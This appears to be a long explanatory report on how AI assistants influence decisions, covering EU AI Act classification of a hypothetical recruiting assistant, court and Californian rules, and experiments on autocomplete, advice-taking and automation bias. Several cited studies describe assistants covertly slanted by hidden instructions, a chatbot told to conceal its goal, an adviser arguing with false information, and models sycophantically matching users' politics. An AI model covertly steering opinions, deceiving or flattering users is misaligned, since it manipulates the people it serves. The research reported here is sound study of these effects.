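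Under Article 6(3), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 6* page, a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". An explanatory recital in the Act describes such a system as one that does not affect the substance, and thereby the outcome, of a decision. The article gives four exemptions, and the Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, illustrates the limits of each.

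| Exemption | Inside it | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Scheduling interviews around people's calendars | Labelling the documents in a visa file "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improving the result of a completed human activity | Flagging contradictions in finished work | Replacing a person's plan with a substantially different one |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Auditing past hiring with anonymised data | Inferring criteria from old decisions and proposing a new assessment |
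| Preparatory task | Giving an official the legal provisions relevant to a benefits claim | Recommending how to decide the claim |

None of the exemptions applies if the system profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate something about them, such as their reliability or performance at work. For example, a tool that checks recruiters' past decisions for inconsistencies loses its exemption if it also evaluates the recruiters. Sorting people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling.

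The provider doesn't have to measure whether its system is "materially influencing" decisions, and no one has to run a trial like the one at Montefiore. The law relies instead on the exemptions, which describe kinds of task that usually have little influence. On the Commission's reading, a system that meets one of the four conditions needs no separate assessment of how much risk it poses. The provider decides for itself whether its system qualifies, records its reasons and registers the system in an EU database. The authorities can challenge the decision later.

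The wording of the exemptions therefore matters, and it isn't final. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warned that the exemptions could be narrower than many providers expect. The Commission accepted comments on the draft until 23 July, and Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) still described the guidelines as a draft on 12 November. According to the compliance company Secure Privacy, the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year. Even that version won't be binding, because only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

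The high-risk rules for hiring software don't apply yet either. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards were late. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) adds that the new date is fixed, so further delays to the standards won't move it, and that systems already on the market by then come under the rules only if their design changes significantly.

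### The recruiting assistant under the EU test

Suppose first that a different company sold each of the manager's six steps as a separate product, for use only in recruitment. The PDF converter would be exempt, because the European Commission gives converting file formats as an example of a preparatory task.

The spreadsheet is exempt as long as it only organises what the applications contain. One of the Commission's examples of exempt software is a tool that extracts information from CVs into a database that recruiters can search. Columns for certificates and dates of employment would fit that description. A column for relevant experience is harder to exempt, because filling it in means deciding whether keeping the books for a family restaurant counts. The Commission treats software that assesses how well a candidate's experience matches the job as high-risk, so this one column could change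 the classification of the whole product.

The draft's recruitment examples do not include a tool that only summarises applications. A seller who relied on an exemption for such a tool would be taking a risk, since the Commission wants the exemptions read narrowly. The Commission accepts that software displaying an "unaltered employment history" may fall outside the category, and a seller could argue that a summary also just presents facts. But a summary that keeps four facts out of forty alters that history, and one that opens with a career break gives the break more weight than the applicant did.

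The labels make the answer fairly clear. The Commission uses the same words as the manager, "useful" and "less useful", for a value judgement that goes beyond a narrow procedural task. It treats scores and rankings the same way. It also describes a high-risk tool that gives recruiters a list of the "top 5 candidates", which they can override. The final request, for a recommendation, can't be preparatory, because a specific recommendation plays a decisive role in the assessment.

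The profiling exception leads to the same result more directly. A program that ranks applicants by suitability uses personal data to predict how they would perform at work, so it cannot qualify for any exemption. For hiring software, this exception may decide more cases than the meaning of "preparatory" does. The ban on "useful" labels probably matters more for programs that sort documents without evaluating the people named in them.

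The manager, however, has a single assistant that does all six things. If several functions together materially influence a decision, the European Commission treats them as one system, and a harmless component loses its exemption. A file converter is part of a high-risk system if it feeds files to the ranking tool, but not if it runs independently on the manager's laptop. A regulator has to classify the whole product rather than single requests, so the product's most influential function determines its classification.

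The result also depends on how the seller describes the assistant. If the seller presents it as suitable for almost any office work and doesn't consistently exclude hiring, the Commission will treat hiring as part of the assistant's purpose. Excluding hiring in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertisements show a recruiter ranking CVs.

If the seller clearly excludes hiring and the manager ranks applicants anyway, the responsibility may move to her employer. *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (Data Protection Report, 2026) points out that an organisation can become a provider by using a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose, such as sifting CVs. It would then take on the duties of a developer, including the technical documentation and the declaration of conformity. The manager's employer could become a provider between her fourth and sixth requests, without anyone at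 the firm deciding to build a hiring system.

Under the EU test, it makes little difference that a person makes the final decision. The European Commission holds that a person's involvement can't change a system's purpose, and that a provider can't avoid the high-risk category simply by requiring human involvement. Human oversight is one of the duties that come with the category. The FDA's test, by contrast, can exempt software because a professional can review its recommendation, so a ranked list of treatments can pass that test while a ranked list of applicants fails the EU's.

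This is partly because doctors and patients usually want the same thing, while employers and applicants often don't. The Commission justifies treating recruitment strictly on the grounds that employers have more power and information. A rejected applicant normally can't see the ranking, let alone check what it was based on.

### SCHUFA and California

The EU Court of Justice considered a more extreme case of influence in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a person will meet future payments and passes the score to banks. A bank had refused a loan to an applicant known as OQ. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision.

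The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the passage quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, treating the score as only a "preparatory act" would leave a gap in legal protection. Banks generally can't explain how the agency calculates a score, and the agency could have refused to explain it by saying it had made no decision.

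The ruling relies on what banks do with the score. Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* quotes the Court's observation that a low score leads to refusal "in almost all cases". This is closer to a measurement of influence than anything in Article 6(3), though it doesn't compare those refusals with what banks would have decided without the score. Some applicants with low scores also have low incomes, and a bank might have refused them anyway. The Court didn't need to know how many, because it was asking whether the score settled the matter in practice. By the same reasoning, the label "less useful" comes close to being the decision if the manager never opens an application that carries it.

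California draws its line closer to full automation. Regulations that the state's privacy agency finalised in September 2025 cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making in significant matters such as hiring and lending. Technology substantially replaces a person if a business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Businesses have until January 2027 to comply.

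The Californian rules would not cover the assistant if a manager read both the ranking and the applications and felt free to disagree, even if the ranking changed her mind about half the candidates. An earlier draft would also have covered technology that "substantially facilitated" a human decision, for instance as a key factor in it, but the agency dropped that wording during the consultation. Under the final rules, coverage depends on whether a person made the decision, regardless of how much the software influenced her.

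### Intended purpose and actual influence

The European and Californian data-protection rules apply to what an organisation does with an output. The FDA's criteria and the AI Act classify products, mainly by their intended purpose. The AI Act defines this as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. Each criterion in the US statute also depends on what the software is "intended" to do.

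Regulators classify software by its intended purpose mainly because of timing. The European Commission explains that a provider must classify a system before putting it on the market, because a high-risk system has to meet the requirements from that moment. At that stage the system has no users whose decisions could be studied, but its provider has described what it is for. A fixed list of purposes also spares most systems in the listed areas from the heavier rules. A test based on purpose also identifies someone who is responsible, as Fogg's definition of persuasive technology does.

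Rules based on intent can fail to cover software that influences people unintentionally. The Commission treats software that recommends parties to voters as high-risk because it is meant to steer votes. It does not treat a general recommendation system that shows people political posts among other content as high-risk, though it acknowledges that such a system can influence their opinions. Rules based on intent would also fail to cover the old default of 30 tablets at Montefiore if nobody had meant it as a recommendation.

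Regulators could answer that the alternative is impractical. Measuring the influence of that one default took a large trial, and a general-purpose assistant may affect thousands of different decisions. Requiring a trial for each before the first sale would be unreasonable.

But the AI Act doesn't always rely on intent. An AI system in a household gas appliance can count as a safety component because its failure could cause a fire or a carbon monoxide leak, even if the maker describes it as a way to save fuel, according to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that the Act's new ban on software that makes sexual images of people without their consent covers systems that lack adequate safeguards if such images are a reasonably foreseeable result, even if the systems weren't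 built for that purpose. The older ban on manipulation, which the European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists among the prohibited practices, applies to certain techniques that have "the objective, or the effect" of distorting someone's behaviour, if significant harm is at least reasonably likely.

Lawmakers could write a similar rule for influence. A company that sells rankings can foresee that people will read the top of the list first, and it could measure the effect once customers were using the product, although a small shift in whom managers interview is harder to recognise than carbon monoxide. The SCHUFA ruling shows that a court can consider what recipients do with an output long after the product has gone on sale.

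Both product tests also depend on whose decision the software supports, but in opposite ways. The European Commission treats a system as high-risk if an employment agency uses it to suggest vacancies to jobseekers. If a jobseeker uses her own system to rank the same vacancies, it falls outside the recruitment category because no employer or agency controls it. The FDA, by contrast, is stricter with software that advises patients directly, because they have no professional to check the advice. The jobseeker has no professional to check it either, and neither does someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave her job. Neither test is likely to apply to the chatbot's answer, because the question is neither medical nor part of an employer's hiring process.

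## How writing suggestions change what users think

Users can easily mistake autocomplete for a tool that only speeds up typing, whereas someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave her job knows she is asking for advice. Suppose the recruiting manager has interviewed one of the applicants and begins a note to a colleague with "I liked her, but". She stops to work out her reservation, and autocomplete suggests "her frequent job changes raise questions about commitment". She hadn't been thinking about the job changes, but they are on the CV and the point seems fair, so she accepts the suggestion and goes on to explain why commitment matters in an accounts department.

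### From composing to judging

Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) call this way of working "reactive writing" in their paper *Reactive Writers*. They had 19 people in the United States and Britain write a short opinion about social media with an assistant that completed their sentences. Immediately afterwards, they showed each participant a replay of the session and asked what the participant had been thinking at particular moments.

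In older accounts of writing, a person reads the question, searches her memory for experiences and arguments, and then looks for words. In these sessions, a suggestion appeared after a pause of about two seconds, often before the writer had come up with anything. One writer recalled, "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence."

When reading suggestions, the writers mostly asked themselves whether they agreed. That takes less effort than composing a sentence, and it lets a lot through, because people agree with many things they would never have thought of saying. One participant had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment because they "weren't wrong". Another read the first few suggestions in full, came to trust them, and then started pressing tab before reading to the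 end.

Writers built on the suggestions they accepted. One accepted the assistant's general claim that social media connects people around the world, felt that it needed support, and added a personal experience. Two participants rejected suggestions they disliked but wrote rebuttals to them, so they still spent part of their essays on topics the assistant had raised.

Nearly all of this felt voluntary to the writers, who knew that they could refuse a suggestion, edit it or delete it later. One argued that the assistant couldn't have been an influence because some of its suggestions had gone unused. The writers approved every word in their essays, but they had no say over which ideas appeared on the screen. One described the suggestions as "more like a default". They weren't strictly defaults, because a suggestion entered the text only if the writer pressed a key, but a finished sentence on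 the screen evidently felt like the normal way to continue.

Bhat and colleagues also analysed logs of 1,291 writing sessions from an earlier experiment, some with an assistant and some without. People with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner, so reading suggestions probably took up much of the time they saved by typing less. If a writer saw at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that the topic appeared in the essay were about four times as high. The odds that it appeared in the words writers typed themselves were still 1.65 times as high.

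Those ratios probably overstate the effect. The assistant continued whatever the writer had begun, so someone already writing about addiction would have seen more suggestions about addiction. Comparing the groups avoids this problem, because people were randomly assigned an assistant that praised social media, one that criticised it, or none. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people without an assistant.

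The assistant was opinionated in both the interviews and the logs. The researchers chose this extreme case to make the process easier to see, and they accept that the effects may be weaker when suggestions are less slanted or appear less often. The assistant also ran on GPT-3, a model older than ChatGPT.

### Whether opinions change too

A slanted essay doesn't prove that its writer's opinion has changed, because to finish sooner she might have accepted a sentence she only half believes. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) describes the experiment that produced the logs, which was an early attempt to test whether writers' opinions change too. The researchers asked 1,506 people to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A hidden instruction made the assistant argue for one side.

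In a survey after the task, 45% of the people who had used the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone, an influence of 10 percentage points by the measure used for the tablets. The critical assistant moved answers by a similar amount in the other direction. The slant in the essays was greatest among people who wrote quickly, so convenience explained part of it, but the slant remained among those who took four to six minutes. The study's main limitation was that the researchers didn't record participants' opinions beforehand. Random assignment made the groups comparable on average, but the researchers couldn't track how any one person's opinion changed.

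Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues closed that gap and tested a rival explanation in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. They ran two experiments with 2,582 people in total. Both were preregistered, meaning that the researchers put their plans on record before collecting the data.

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes a first experiment in which 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Some wrote alone, while others saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to favour the tests. Afterwards, everyone answered questions about testing, mixed with unrelated ones to disguise the purpose. On a scale from 1 to 5, those who saw suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the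 assistant's position than those who wrote alone. An average shift of that size could mean that about half of them moved one step, for example from "not sure" to the next answer towards yes.

Another possible explanation was that people had learned some arguments from the suggestions, which would be a fairly ordinary and often welcome kind of influence. To test this, another group read a list of the AI's arguments and then wrote without help. The list had a weaker effect than the autocomplete, so the content of the arguments can't account for the whole shift. The cause of the rest is less clear. People saw the list once, before they began writing, whereas the suggestions kept appearing when they paused, so timing and repetition may matter as much as the act of writing.

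About 30% of the people with the assistant accepted none of its words, and their opinions also shifted. This fits the interviews, in which even unwanted suggestions changed what people wrote about. The shift in this group is weaker evidence than the main result because these people selected themselves and may have differed from the rest in other ways.

For the second experiment, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before each wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The suggestions came from GPT-4 and leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes a participant who typed "In my view," after which the assistant suggested adding that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the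 constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. People who saw such suggestions moved from their earlier answers towards the assistant's side, while people who wrote alone did not.

Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments weren't designed to identify the psychological cause, and mentioned several possibilities. People may adjust their stated opinion to match what they have just written, or they may infer their opinion from it, much as they might infer someone else's. The arguments they have just worked with may also come to mind more easily. If so, the shift might fade within days as the arguments become harder to recall. Nobody knows whether it does, because the final survey came soon after the writing.

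### Noticing the bias, and being warned of it

According to Science News, roughly three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that the assistant had influenced them. The wording makes the first figure a little hard to interpret, since a person can find an argument reasonable while knowing it is one-sided. The 2023 experiment used a similar question and split the answers by opinion. Only 10% of the people whose opinion the suggestions supported noticed that they were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those whose opinion they opposed. Even in the second group, more than half thought the suggestions were balanced.

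In the second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others about it immediately afterwards. Neither approach measurably changed the shift in their views. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, discussed the result in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

Warnings have worked better against chatbots. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Without a notice, support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. With a label saying the content was AI-generated, the rise was almost the same (13.1 points), presumably because nearly everyone already knew. When the notice also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to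 conceal its goal, support rose by only 6.3 points. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) told some Americans that ChatGPT was biased against their party, which reduced ChatGPT's effect on their economic beliefs by 28%.

The wording may explain part of the difference. Science News compares the warning in the autocomplete experiment to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, which is much vaguer than a copy of the chatbot's instructions. The form of the software probably matters too. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's study, people who had received the strongest warning wrote more and argued more. Users can argue with a chatbot, but an autocomplete suggestion appears in the first person as the next words of their own sentence, and even a wary writer must judge each one in a second or two. This explanation is a guess, since no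 one has tried the same warning on both kinds of software.

### Opinions that people approve

Many people now skip autocomplete and ask a model for a whole paragraph. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when they do. Unlike the autocomplete experiments, it used ordinary 2025 versions of Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT that had not been told to take a side.

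The main study involved 1,501 British adults. For each of three political proposals, participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons, and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. One of the models then received the rating, the reasons or the paragraph, and wrote its own version. Participants were told to edit that version until it reflected their opinion. They changed nothing in 77% of cases, and most of the edits in the other 23% were minor. When asked which text they would rather use to explain their opinion to someone, they chose the AI version 63% of the time.

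About 10,000 other people then rated the paragraphs without knowing where they came from. When they read the AI version, they judged the same writers to be more politically extreme (by 4.5 points out of 100), more confident (by 7.8) and slightly less open to changing their minds. The writers also seemed better educated and less angry. Those whose own prose sounded unsure gained about 18 points of apparent confidence, while writers who already sounded confident gained fewer than three.

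The participants had written down their opinions before they saw any AI text, so reactive writing can't explain these results. The main study measured how AI text changes what other people believe the user thinks, and didn't measure whether the writers' own opinions changed. This effect could matter a good deal to the manager, whose colleague may read a mild reservation about an applicant as a firm objection. A follow-up with about 8,000 new readers found that the AI versions also moved readers' own opinions slightly more than the human versions did (by 1.4 points out of 100).

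The AI versions may have expressed people's views more accurately, since someone with strong views and weak prose may come across as milder than she is. In just over half of the cases where people preferred the AI text, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own words. But participants disliked the idea of software making their politics look more extreme, rating its acceptability at 35 out of 100 on average. In a follow-up with 669 new writers, warnings about such effects did not change how often people edited or which version they preferred.

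Röttger and colleagues also tried to correct the model's exaggeration. Instructing it to preserve the writer's position had no significant effect. They cut the exaggeration by more than half by generating several drafts and selecting the one that a second system predicted would distort the position least. But writers then preferred the AI version in 49% of cases, down from 59%.

The distortion was smaller when the model had the writer's full paragraph to work from, but it didn't disappear. Even a light edit can change what a work says, which is a problem for rules such as the EU's exemption for software that improves finished human work. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, using several kinds of instruction, including one to correct only the grammar. One student had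 concluded that the benefits did not outweigh the drawbacks and that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". A grammar edit turned this doubt about whether to have the cars into a condition for introducing them, by removing the "perhaps" and adding that the country would not be ready until it could introduce them efficiently enough to gain their advantages.

### Assistants that nobody biased on purpose

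The autocomplete experiments show what a slanted assistant can do, but they are a poor guide to the effect of an ordinary one. In the 2023 study, independent raters found that 86% of the full sentences the assistant suggested took the side the researchers had chosen. Few commercial products are likely to be so consistent. The participants were also new to the task, and earned $1.50 for about six minutes' work on a question the researchers had set. People writing about something that matters to them may resist more. But they may also use the same assistant every day for years, and none of these experiments covered more than one essay. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite studies in which the effects of persuasive chatbot conversations lasted for weeks, but no comparable study has followed up autocomplete users. Jakesch, Bhat and Naaman worked on all three studies of deliberately slanted autocomplete,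 so a replication by another team would be valuable.

None of these experiments gave people ordinary autocomplete and then measured their opinions, though two came close. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) gave ordinary writing suggestions to 118 people in India and the United States, and the Indian participants' writing moved towards Western styles. Their beliefs may or may not have changed too. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) did measure beliefs, but after people had spoken aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes about whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. Even when the researchers gave the model no position to defend, opinions shifted in a feminist direction.

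Writing suggestions without a deliberate slant still influence users, but the direction is harder to predict. In the user study by Abdulhai and colleagues, people who had a model write most of their essay on whether money leads to happiness were about 69% more likely than people without AI to end up neutral. These people had chosen to rely on the model that heavily, and some may have had no strong opinion to begin with. Röttger and colleagues found nearly the reverse, with writers appearing more extreme. This is probably because their models always received the writer's position and could argue it more firmly than the writer had, whereas a model given only the essay question tends to present both sides.

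A model's political lean can also change with the user. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports that models which gave progressive answers by default gave recognisably conservative ones when the user seemed conservative. An assistant that adapts like this would mostly push people further in the direction they already lean. Naaman warns that a biased model could decide an election by moving 20,000 people in Pennsylvania, but those people would have to move in the same direction. Shifts in one direction are most plausible on subjects where the model has a steady preference and users don't reveal their views, such as which facts about a job applicant deserve a mention.

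The mechanism that Bhat and colleagues describe doesn't depend on political slant. Any suggestion that appears while a writer pauses puts one idea ahead of others, and "her frequent job changes" does this as effectively as an argument about the death penalty. They advise designers to complete sentences in the text only when it is clear where the writer is heading, and to put new ideas in a sidebar. Naaman writes down his own thoughts before turning to AI. Some evidence supports this habit. In the study by Abdulhai and colleagues, people who used the model only for information or advice wrote essays much like those of people without it. But the habit protects the original idea better than the final wording, because Röttger's participants had also written their thoughts down first.

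Switching models can change which ideas users see. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found significant differences in how models framed answers to everyday political questions. The 2023 experiment gives a rough idea of how large the effect of a switch could be. Its two assistants each moved survey answers by about a fifth of a standard deviation, in opposite directions, so moving a user from one to the other would presumably have had about twice the effect of introducing either. The assistants used the same model and interface, and differed only in that the hidden instructions contained the word "good" for one and "bad" for the other.

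## How recommendations change what users decide

A person who asks for a recommendation may already have an answer in mind, unlike a writer who pauses and sees an autocomplete suggestion. If a recruiting manager asks a software assistant what salary to offer a new accountant, she can keep her own figure, adopt the assistant's, or choose one in between.

### How far people move towards advice

For numerical advice, researchers usually measure this with the weight of advice:

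weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the manager first thinks of £38,000, the assistant recommends £43,000, and she offers £40,000. She has moved £2,000 of the £5,000 between her figure and the assistant's, so the weight of advice is 0.4. A weight of 0 means she ignored the assistant, and 1 means she adopted its figure. Her offer is an average weighted 60% towards her own figure and 40% towards the assistant's.

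A weight of 0.4 is fairly typical. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), when people revised their forecasts after seeing a recommendation, the average weight was 0.41 for a personal AI, 0.38 for an enterprise AI and 0.44 for a human expert. The measure is unreliable when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the assistant had recommended £38,100 and the manager had rounded up to £38,500, the weight would be 5. The researchers therefore excluded cases with small gaps and capped the ratio at 1. When they estimated the weights with a statistical model instead, the enterprise AI had the highest weight (0.65, against 0.55 for each of the others), so the ranking depends on the method. The measure also can't capture the effect of advice that matches the first estimate, because the formula divides by zero, even though an assistant that recommends exactly £38,000 may make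 the manager much surer of her figure.

In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared two randomly assigned versions of AI advice, whereas weight of advice compares a person's judgements before and after receiving advice. They asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products, with a bonus that depended on performance. Each employee then saw one of two recommendations and could revise their choices. Using the same product information, GPT-4 Turbo had produced a fairly aggressive portfolio and GPT-4o a more cautious one. The participants knew only that the advice came from an AI system.

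The final portfolios reflected about 37% of the difference between the two recommendations. Roughly a fifth of the savers changed nothing, and the rest moved about halfway towards the recommendation they received. A short explanation made no detectable difference, although *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people adopted moral advice less often when the AI justified it badly. The aggressive advice led savers to take more risk for a higher expected return, with no detectable change in return relative to risk. Neither portfolio was an error that a saver could have caught. The risk a saver took with her pension depended partly on which model advised her, and she had no way of knowing that the other would have given different advice.

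### Automation bias

Moving 40% of the way towards advice can be sensible, for instance if the adviser knows a little less than the person deciding. Automation bias, which worries the FDA in urgent cases, means relying on the system too much. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes two errors that result. In an error of commission, someone follows wrong advice despite having evidence against it. For example, a manager might reject an applicant because the assistant reports that he lacks a certificate, although she has seen it in his file. In an error of omission, someone fails to act because the system didn't prompt them. If the assistant doesn't flag an expired licence, the manager may not think to check the date.

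Researchers first described the bias in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. The review's clearest experimental estimate comes from a study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The researchers had planted the errors, and a hospital would presumably not keep a product that was wrong 30% of the time, so the figures show how readers respond to bad suggestions rather than how often bad suggestions occur in practice.

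Language models can mislead doctors in the same way, even doctors trained to use them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered critical evaluation of AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given error-free advice, a gap of 14 points after adjustment. Because every physician had access to the model, the trial shows the effect of wrong advice compared with correct advice, but it can't show whether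 the physicians given errors would have done better alone.

These experiments included a recommendation for every case, so they mostly measure errors of commission. Errors of omission may matter more for the manager, who will probably never open most of the applications her assistant labels "less useful".

Evidence from ordinary clinical work is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes written by physicians with and without a chatbot's assistance. A classifier could barely distinguish the two sets, and they didn't differ significantly on diagnosis, tests or treatment plans. Wholesale copying would probably have shown up in this comparison, but the chatbot could have changed some individual decisions and still left the notes alike on average.

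### Learning when to ignore the assistant

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people rely less on an assistant that keeps getting things wrong, as a sensible user would. Undergraduates answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI adviser, which had instructions to argue for a set answer as persuasively as it could, using false information if necessary. In the first four conversations, the adviser was always right for some students and always wrong for others. The fifth tested how much the students still relied on its advice.

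In the third experiment, which had 420 participants, the adviser used the fifth conversation to argue against a correct answer that students held with an average confidence of 95%. Among students who had seen the correct answer after every conversation, an adviser with a perfect record persuaded 67%, and one that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded 21%. Among students who got no such feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that chance could explain. In an earlier experiment, also without feedback, the last question was one that the student had been unsure about, and the adviser persuaded about 90% of students whatever its record.

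Students' trust in the adviser started high and fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes, whereas Jones and colleagues had expected it to build as the adviser proved reliable. Students could somewhat resist wrong advice when they felt they knew the answer. In the first conversation, which was always about a question they had answered confidently, an adviser that disagreed with them persuaded them 84% of the time when it was right and 57% when it was wrong.

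The manager is in much the same position as the students without feedback, because she learns little about how good her hiring decisions were, and learns it late.

This adviser moved people much further than other systems instructed to persuade usually do. In the first experiment, students' confidence shifted by an average of 33 points towards its answer. Jones and colleagues put the usual change in comparable studies at around 10 points, citing among others the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which language models discussed political issues with people. The British adults whose chatbot argued for a policy moved by a similar amount. One likely reason for the larger shift is that the students had little confidence in the answers they were defending. They had formed their guesses about a physics puzzle about a minute earlier, whereas people have often held their political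 opinions for years. Many questions that people bring to an assistant are probably more like the puzzle, because people ask them when they don't know the answer.

People can also find an adviser convincing without acting on its advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided on a donation after talking to a chatbot, another person or nobody. They rated the chatbot as more rational, trustworthy, convincing and sycophantic than the human adviser, but donations did not differ between the groups. This is a good reason to be cautious about studies that rely on what people say they did, such as one cited in *Tailored to you*, in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation.

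### Bias that stays in the user's own judgement

In the experiments described above, people reacted to a recommendation they had just seen. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) tested whether recommendations also change the judgements people make before they see the next recommendation. Fifty people saw sets of twelve faces, each for half a second, and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad. The recommendations came from an image-recognition program trained on the answers of earlier participants, who had called 53% of the sets sad. The program exaggerated this slight bias and called 65% of the sets sad.

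In each of 300 rounds, a participant gave an answer, saw an AI program's answer and could then switch. When the program disagreed, people switched 33% of the time. A separate group who saw other people's answers switched in only 11% of disagreements. Much of this difference came from how the researchers labelled the answers. When they falsely labelled human answers as an AI's, people switched 32% of the time, and when they falsely labelled the program's answers as a person's, people switched 17% of the time.

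The participants' first answers changed too. Before working with the program, they called 49.9% of the sets sad. This rose to 56.3% while they were working with it, and to 61.4% by the last block of rounds. They gave each first answer before seeing the program's answer for that set, so they had picked up its bias rather than copied individual answers. The experiment took place in one session, and Glickman and Sharot leave open how long the effect lasts.

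In another of their experiments, people estimated what share of a cloud of dots was moving to the right, and one program overestimated it by about 25 points. People's estimates rose by only about 2 points. They thought this program had influenced them less than an accurate one had, but by the researchers' measures the two had influenced them equally.

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, found that people kept repeating a simulated AI's errors after its recommendations were removed. Participants sorted images of invented tissue samples by whether most cells were dark or light. The AI labelled each sample "positive" or "negative". It labelled 50 of the 60 samples correctly but was always wrong about one type, which had a 40 to 60 split. In the second experiment, with 199 people, those who saw the labels misclassified 35% of these samples, compared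 with 6% among people working alone. After the labels were removed, the first group still misclassified 18%, compared with 5%. They also leaned the AI's way on new samples that were split evenly, which the instructions didn't say how to classify.

A third experiment found that doing the task alone first did not protect people. One group sorted 40 samples unaided and got 7% of the difficult type wrong. When the labels appeared, their error rate rose to 37%, the same as for the group who had seen labels from the start. This happened even though the correct answer was visible in every image and about 81% of the participants noticed that the AI made mistakes.

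Two other experiments are closer to hiring decisions than those with faces and coloured cells. Glickman and Sharot asked people to choose, from photographs of six strangers, the one most likely to be a financial manager. They chose the white man 32% of the time. They then briefly viewed pictures of "financial managers" made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed white men, and afterwards chose the white man 38% of the time. People who looked at abstract patterns instead showed no such rise.

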